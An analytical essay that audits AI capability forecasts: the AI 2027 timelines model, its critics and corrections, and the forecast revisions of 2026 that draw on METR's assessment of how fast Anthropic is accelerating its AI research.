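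An auditor would also ask whether a simpler model would do. METR's long-term trend needs only a starting point and a doubling time of seven months, and it reaches Jurkovic's threshold in early 2031 and Lifland's in late 2034. titotal argued that about a dozen data points cannot support a much more complicated model. Lifland and colleagues answered that they would have adjusted a simple trend by intuition anyway, for instance because AI will speed up AI research, and that writing the adjustments into a model lets other people see them. That is a good reason to publish the adjustments, but it doesn't make the resulting date more reliable than the intuitions behind it. Reporting the simple trend as well would have shown readers how much of the forecast came from the data and how much from the adjustments.

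### Rule 2: why progress should accelerate

The assumption that most needs defending is that each doubling becomes easier, even before AI helps with the research. Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave several reasons for it, including the recent faster trend. In a footnote, they added that companies had begun to release their systems sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts against the assumption, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was. If an old system was released seven months after it was finished and a new one after only one month, the two were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

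Lifland and colleagues now rely mainly on two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at every coding task would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd. The disagreement is partly about what an infinite horizon means. Under the forecasters' definition, an AI only has to match what people can do, and it gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

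They illustrate this with human programmers running at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can recognise a correct solution, which is often the hardest part of a long project.

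The second argument is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. A programmer who can manage a 100-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal doubted that this holds for AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

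titotal also asked what would cause the very fast improvement at the end of the curve. With the model's central values, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, which leaves little time to build more computers or train a new system. The forecasters could say that this lies well beyond Lifland's central threshold of 10 years. But his range extends to 1,200 years, so some runs of the simulation do depend on that part of the curve.

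The argument from infinite horizons may well be right, but it implies only that the curve must bend upwards eventually, not when it starts to bend or how sharply, so we can infer little about 2027 from it. When Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland replied that relying on intuition was currently unavoidable in this kind of forecasting.

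Another assumption in the original model, much easier to miss, was that if AI doubled the pace at which researchers worked, software would improve twice as fast and continue to do so. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the same effort produces less progress later. Correcting this in May 2025 delayed the median by 13 months in the first method and eight in the second, more than any other change made that month. The correction followed feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson.

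### Rule 3: two inputs with no range

The forecasters acknowledged uncertainty in most of the model's inputs by giving them wide ranges. Lifland's 80% range for the date of a superhuman coder ran from 2025 to 2039 by the first method and from 2025 to beyond 2050 by the second. But the original model fixed α at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every run. Lifland later told AXRP that he had chosen the value of α because it seemed roughly reasonable.

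The starting horizon matters little. If it had been 30 minutes instead of 15, the exponential curve would reach any threshold 4.5 months sooner, and the superexponential curve would reach Lifland's threshold about a month sooner. Lifland and colleagues correctly said that adding a range would not have much effect.

The choice of α matters more. Raising it from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's threshold forward from 51 months to 28. In May 2025 he gave α a range, which delayed the median forecast by only about a month. Values on both sides of 10% can widen the range of dates without moving the median, so the small delay is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

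Lifland has since tried to derive α from his own judgement of how hard various steps would be, without first checking what α his answers implied. His comparison of tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks implied an α of 7%, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. The horizon would reach 10 years of work after about 45 months if α were 7% throughout, and after about 15 months if it were 30%. His answers suggest that the equation has the wrong shape, with too much acceleration for short tasks and too little for long ones. He looked for a better equation that was similarly simple, did not find one, and kept the old one with a central α of 8%.

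The historical data do not settle the matter either. titotal fitted the forecasters' superexponential and a more gently accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. Both fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that could each be defended by emphasising some of the data and discounting the rest. Their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and colleagues agreed with this part of the critique. They accept that the recent acceleration is weak evidence for their curve and rely instead on the two arguments about long tasks.

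### Rule 4: running the model backwards

Modellers can test a forecasting model before its predictions come due by running it backwards and comparing the result with what has already happened. titotal did this and found that the model's multiplier for the effect of AI on research was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. The forecasters themselves believed that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%.

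The cause was a programming error. The multiplier was supposed to rise from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the multiplier should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The first method never gives a value below 1, however far back it is applied, while the second gives values that fall steadily towards zero. The model attributes half of all progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so the error made modelled AI progress at the halfway point about twice as fast as in 2024, instead of about 1.4 times as fast.

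Correcting this error delayed the median by about nine months. Together with the changes made in May, this moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That is still substantial, as Lifland and colleagues stress, but the model's median moved by more than two years within months of publication, so the model was not ready to support a date given to the nearest month.

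After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better than before, while the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. The forecasters attributed the good match largely to luck and said they would have found the error if they had run the test before publishing. They also warned against relying too much on the test, because METR's trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. That caution is reasonable for a trend that may have changed, but it would not have excused a research multiplier below 1, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs and needed no data to detect.

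The forecasters had offered rewards for finding errors before anyone found these mistakes, and they paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They also listed how much each change in May had moved the forecast. Zvi remarked in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to publish a wrong answer at length and then make it less wrong. This works for a specialist forum, but most readers of the first version never see the corrections.

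### Rule 5: the graph and the benchmark

The forecasters published their code, about 300 lines, along with tables of their inputs and the reasons for many of them. Without the code, titotal could not have found most of the faults. *The practical value of flawed models* also used the code to run the model with the chance of superexponential growth set to almost zero. Few of the policy models that Saltelli and his colleagues audited were as open.

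The write-up was less clear than the code. It gave almost no equations, so readers had to work out the superexponential curve from one sentence about doublings. It also used the word "exponential" for a curve that becomes steeper than exponential once AI speeds up research. The forecasters have since added a note that the label describes the curve before that speedup.

The best-known AI 2027 graph did not come from the timelines model. It showed a smooth curve of rising time horizons with a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. Lifland had planned to replace it with a run from the simulation but ran out of time. The AI 2027 team then circulated the graph with results for newly released AI systems added, and described them as consistent with their prediction. They later discovered that an error in the graph's code had also given the curve the wrong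 shape.

Lifland and colleagues apologised for the error but argued that titotal had exaggerated its importance. The curve on the graph was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. If new systems that landed on the curve had been compared with the model's own path, they would have been above it and looked like stronger evidence for an early date. The direction of the error suggests that nobody was trying to exaggerate. But for months the public compared new AI systems with a line that did not represent an actual forecast.

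The RE-Bench estimate has a similar problem. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. They had to choose a ceiling for the curve, the highest possible score, and assumed it was about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the result implied that AI had already almost reached it. The forecasters were right to reject that result, since they had good grounds for thinking that much higher scores were possible. But titotal's fit shows that the data could not determine the ceiling, and with a ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never have reached the target.

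The simulation used ranges that the forecasters chose by judgement, not the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, but the April version has them in a table, and titotal withdrew the accusation and apologised. titotal still maintained that the write-up gave the impression that the simulation used the curve. The forecasters agreed that they could have been clearer, but pointed out that their ranges could not have differed if both had come from the same curve.

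The only reason the write-up gave for departing from the curve was that no new record score had appeared in early 2025, which is a reason to expect a later date. Lifland's range extends much later, but the write-up doesn't explain why Jurkovic's does not.

### Rule 6: what the date is for

Lifland and Jurkovic stated at the top of the forecast that they assumed no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supplies, and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Anyone who quotes the date should quote these conditions too. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters moved their median from 2032 to 2033 when they allowed for government intervention, geopolitical trouble and mistakes by the companies.

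A government therefore cannot use the model to learn what a slowdown would achieve. The model also doesn't cover who would gain or lose from a superhuman coder, and the people who supplied its inputs were all forecasters or AI researchers. These limits are not faults in a forecast of a technical milestone, but they would become faults if a ministry treated the date as an answer to what it should do.

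titotal's broadest objection was that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should prefer plans that will work across a wide range of possible futures. Lifland and colleagues replied that nobody can avoid assuming something about the date. A student deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to weigh the chance that AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off. A student who ignores the question is assuming that the chance is small. They argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the best model available lets other people improve on it. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted titotal's technical criticisms but found the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

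The forecasters have the stronger argument about whether to publish. Even titotal's six curves mostly put a superhuman coder within ten years, which is soon enough to matter to a law student or a government. But the model cannot justify choosing a plan that would succeed if the date were 2027 and fail if it were 2031, because which of those years it gives depends largely on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

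Readers can at least check the scenario as time passes. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the actual pace at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### Rule 7: varying everything together

The simulation draws nearly all its inputs at random in each run, which is a proper uncertainty analysis and more than most of the audited policy models had. The forecasters did not calculate which inputs caused the spread in the results. A rough calculation for the first method, leaving out AI's effect on research, can use the published ranges for the doubling time (2.5 to 9 months) and for Lifland's threshold, and let α vary from 5% to 15%.

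On the superexponential curve, the doubling time accounts for about 80% of the variance in the waiting time, while α and the threshold account for less than 10% each. titotal was right that α needed a range, but within this range it matters much less than the doubling time, which the forecasters had varied from the start. On the exponential curve, the threshold's share rises to about a quarter, so testing it only on the superexponential curve would understate how much the definition of a superhuman coder matters.

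Changing one input at a time can also produce nonsense in this model. Shortening the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays the point at which the superexponential curve reaches 10 years of work by only eight months. titotal took this as a sign that something was badly wrong with the equation.

Lifland and colleagues replied that the doubling time has to change along with the starting horizon. In their view, doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, so a less capable AI should start with slower ones. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks today, the first doubling should take about 8.4 months instead of 4.5, and the ceiling would rise from 45 months to 84. This answer is sound and removes the paradox, but it means that two inputs that look independent are linked, and users of the original code had to know that themselves.

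The list of changes from May 2025 has a similar limitation. For the first method, the separate effects on the median add up to a delay of 21 months, but all the changes together delayed it by 18 months. Lifland attributed the difference to random variation between simulations, which may be right, but interactions between the changes could also produce it. The list of separate effects is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

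## AI forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026, examined by the same rules

The AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model at the end of December 2025 and revised its forecasts three times in the following year. The new model gave dates several years later than the old one, and the revisions brought them back to 2027. The table gives the medians of two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An automated coder is an AI that can take over all of a leading company's programming. The last row covers a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which can also replace the company's researchers.

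| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more ways of setting the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

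### A later date from a rebuilt model

The new model still starts from METR's time horizons but adds a simulation of how programmers, AI systems and computing power for experiments combine to improve a company's software. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares it with the old model, using Lifland's central values in both. The old model gave a date of January 2027 for a superhuman coder if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, and September 2028 if every doubling takes equally long. The new model gave December 2031.

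The forecasters broke down the five years between the first and last of these dates. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers. Limits on computing power for experiments, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and revised values for other parameters add about a year each. The forecasters attribute only 0.6 of a year, about an eighth of the total, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Some of the delay was already known, because the comparison starts from the April 2025 model and so includes the corrections for diminishing returns and for the faulty research multiplier.

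Lifland's original range of dates for a superhuman coder was wide, but every run behind it used the same equations. The model had no input for the computing power researchers need for experiments, just as the Yucca Mountain model had no cracks in the rock, so no run could show the effect of a shortage. When the same people rebuilt the model with little new data, the result moved by three to five years, which is a rough guide to this structural uncertainty.

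The December model does well on rules 2 and 5. Anyone can change its parameters on a public website, and the forecasters state that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo also reported that if doublings do not get faster, the automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034, with his other inputs unchanged, or in 2030 if horizons double every four months. He was less open about some private information that pushed him towards earlier dates, and readers could not assess it.

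Both forecasters adjusted the results to allow for mistakes they had not found. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because a similar adjustment to the old model had turned out well. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range in both directions. Kokotajlo's approach is easier to defend because an undiscovered error could make a forecast too early or too late, although large projects tend to run late, which supports Lifland's approach.

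### New data and a lower threshold

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace. The trends continued, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he and Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. They added results for three new systems and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. It is harder to accuse forecasters of fitting a model to a conclusion when they say in advance what would change their minds and then follow through.

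Another of the April changes is more doubtful. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the threshold to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months at his new doubling time. Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast twice, through its test results and through the threshold. Both changes may be right if the system was more useful in practice than its score implied. But nobody has measured the threshold, so an auditor would want to know what Kokotajlo had seen beyond the score.

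### Three ways to set the date

By August the forecasters considered the unknown threshold a serious weakness of the time horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they added two alternatives. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the leading company's revenue to a level they guess would correspond to full automation of coding.

The simplest version of the speed-up method needs three parameters. Write s for the current speed-up, S for the speed-up at which AI can replace programmers, and D for the time in which the speed-up minus one doubles. Subtracting one is necessary because a speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help. The waiting time is

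t = D × log₂[(S − 1) / (s − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central values were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the results for other values the forecasters mention.

| Inputs | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central values | 21 |
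| Target of 32, the full model's central value | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 |
| Current speed-up of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Both survey values together | 9 |

The target has little effect on the result, which supports the forecasters' claim that this method depends less on a guessed threshold. The current speed-up has a large effect, even though it is already happening. Kokotajlo's lower bound for it comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Someone who trusts the staff surveys for the current speed-up will probably also trust them for the doubling time, as in the last row. Drawing the two inputs independently would therefore make the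 range too narrow.

The forecasters think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but not if they add the same amount each time. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the part above 1) grew 12-fold. If both figures were 0.2 too high, the gain actually grew 56-fold. The doubling time depends heavily on the small gain reported in the first survey. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that such a survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people answer such questions unreliably.

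All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. They also disclosed, as few modellers do, that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his speed-up parameters.

The agreement is still weak evidence. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. Averaging three methods reduces the error to about 7 months if their errors are independent, but only to about 11 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. One person chose the parameters for all three methods, and each method fed into the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff. The forecasters' final medians also suggest that personal judgement is the common factor. Kokotajlo's was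 November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, although all three had used the same methods. A better test would give each method to a different person who had not seen the other results.

The August update also specified that the forecasts now assume AI development as fast as is technically feasible. The supplementary material had implied that they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some forecasters had assumed that nobody would. This correction is important under rule 6, because two forecasters' dates are not comparable if the forecasters were answering different questions.

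### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In November 2026, an outside estimate changed the forecast more than any of these revisions had. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen staff interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

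The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the score grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the estimates of how much the growth sped up.

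| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and the low end of the range would mean almost no acceleration. METR deserves credit under rules 3 and 7 for publishing that range, because the confidence interval alone would have made the estimate look much more certain.

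Conclusions can also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also suggest that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data are evidence against that. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend need to know how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a faster rate, because only the faster rate adds to the gain every month.

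METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The figure is a judgement, like Carlsmith's credences, and other explanations are easy to find. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration across the industry to April 2024, when companies were starting to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pace of progress had therefore nearly doubled once before, when AI was doing little of the research. METR accepts that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another favoured a different non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

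Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers evidence on the other side, calculating how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work faster by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and diminishing returns raise the figure to perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

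The match is less impressive than it looks, because the chain can produce many other answers. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for diminishing returns, the required speed-up is about 6 if labour has the same weight as computing power, under 4 if labour has a weight of 0.7, and about 21 if it has a weight of 0.3. Cotra says that a figure much higher or lower than ten is plausible. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

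### Evidence that belongs to the company

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but readers cannot see its reasons.

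Under the American guidelines that inspired rule 5, an outsider should be able to repeat an analysis with the same data. The benchmark trend partly meets this standard, as dprkay's redrawn graphs show, but the 80% figure doesn't meet it at all. METR did the next best thing by publishing a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, that a colleague had reviewed that person's work, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

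Even full access is limited when the company decides what to hand over. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask to run its own tests on the unreleased models. But according to Mowshowitz, the result surprised METR's team, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped it.

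Anthropic's commercial argument for secrecy is reasonable but weakens with time. The company could agree to publish the redacted passages after a year, when rivals would gain less from them. A second team could examine the same data without seeing METR's conclusions, which would show how far the 80% depends on who makes the judgement. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, a congressional subpoena for the full report. None of these measures would give the public the data immediately, but the first two would create a real chance of exposing a mistake.

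### From METR's estimate to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They drew mainly on METR's assessment, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

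METR's two central estimates imply roughly that figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3. AI's contribution is 1.15 if the overall rate is 1.3 and AI causes half of the increase, and 2.6 if the rate is 3 and AI causes 80% of it.

The forecasters' August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three. They kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This assumes that the model was sound and an unlikely outcome occurred, but the model may instead have been wrong. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up if it was. Observing the speed-up would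 then raise the chance that the model was badly wrong to about 45%. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion, so under rule 1 they had little basis for relying on its filtered runs.

They also used simpler methods alongside those runs. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, a trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. These methods are easier to check, but most of them use data from one company, so their rough agreement has the same weakness as the agreement in August.

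A superhuman researcher also needs abilities that benchmarks measure poorly. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, and models may improve at them quickly. But a forecast based on well-specified tasks depends on the assumption that judgement will keep up, which deserves as much attention as the 1.7.

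The forecasters warned that they had published quickly, because they thought the subject urgent, and might have made errors. Saltelli's answer to the pandemic modellers, that it is always urgent, applies here too. The forecasters could have shown within a day how the date changes if AI's contribution is 1.15 or 2.6.

### Who gains from an early or a late date

The November forecast was published with a call to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Its authors had already published policy proposals, and an early date makes those proposals look more urgent. In December 2025, however, they moved their dates later, even though this weakened their best-known story. A forecast that assumes no slowdown can be a legitimate reason to propose one, but the proposal also needs an argument that a pause would work and would do more good than harm.

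Rule 1 also covers who else is involved. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the April 2025 forecast based on METR's time horizons, now contributes to METR's work on them. Cotra also works at METR, although she had no part in the Anthropic assessment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her article before she published it. Such connections are normal in a small field and do not imply bad faith, but they make agreement between these people weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. The group is also far from being an extended peer community.

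Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up progress. Rapid progress attracts investors, and the company sold shares to the public in November. But under its safety policy, AI that doubles the pace of progress crosses a threshold, so it has a reason to report slightly less than that. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. "About two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that in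 early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

We should ask the same questions of people who benefit from a late date. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation gains if legislators believe that powerful systems are decades away, and so does a politician who has promised not to regulate. Like the beryllium manufacturers, they don't need a model of their own, because they can demand certainty from people who do have one. Scholars who have staked their reputations on slow progress also have something to lose.

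Late dates can also depend on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Full automation should be possible fairly soon after machines outperform people at every task, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Anyone who quotes 2116 as the view of experts should also quote 2047.

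Reports that repeat a number can also leave out its conditions. AP (2026) introduced METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's claim was about well-specified tasks and gave a wide range.

### A correct forecast and a sound model

In August the forecasters put the real pace of events at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, with the speed-up of AI research well behind the other measures. By November they thought AI was accelerating progress as much as the scenario had projected for about April 2027, five months ahead of schedule. The August figure combines many measurements, while the November one is based on METR's two estimates, so the change does not mean that events as a whole moved ahead of the scenario in three months. For instance, China had not merged its AI projects by August, although it had in the scenario.

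The arrival of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would not prove that the original timelines model was right, though many readers will conclude that it was. The model's early date came partly from a programming error and from ignoring diminishing returns, and both would still be mistakes. Suppose a reader had given the original model a 10% chance of describing the process correctly and a rival model 90%. If the probability of an arrival in 2027 is 40% under the original model and 20% under the rival, an arrival that year would raise the original's chance of being correct to only 18%.

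A close match between forecast and measured time horizons proves little. METR's 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, the original model's exponential curve would put it at about 22 hours and its superexponential curve at about 48, before any effect of AI on research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI systems are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research but are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, their update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks to the original set. Because the measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks, a supporter of either curve could call any result between the two a success, even though the curves reach Lifland's threshold of ten years of work three years apart.

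A model that is mostly right can also produce a wrong date. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later assessment that she had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year gives a 14-fold improvement and 200% a 59,000-fold one. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper about one task. A hunt for assumptions could have identified it as weakly supported and very influential, but would not have shown whether the true rate was higher or lower.

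Failing an audit does not show that a forecast is wrong. The December model was better tested and better documented than the one it replaced, but if METR is right, it was less accurate about 2026. METR's 80% figure fails rule 5 and may still be accurate. When a model fails an audit, readers lose a reason to believe its date and must rely on their other evidence, but they don't gain a reason to believe a later date. A legislator who rejects the 2027 forecast because of its faults, and then plans as if nothing will happen before 2040, is relying on a different forecast, which nobody has audited.
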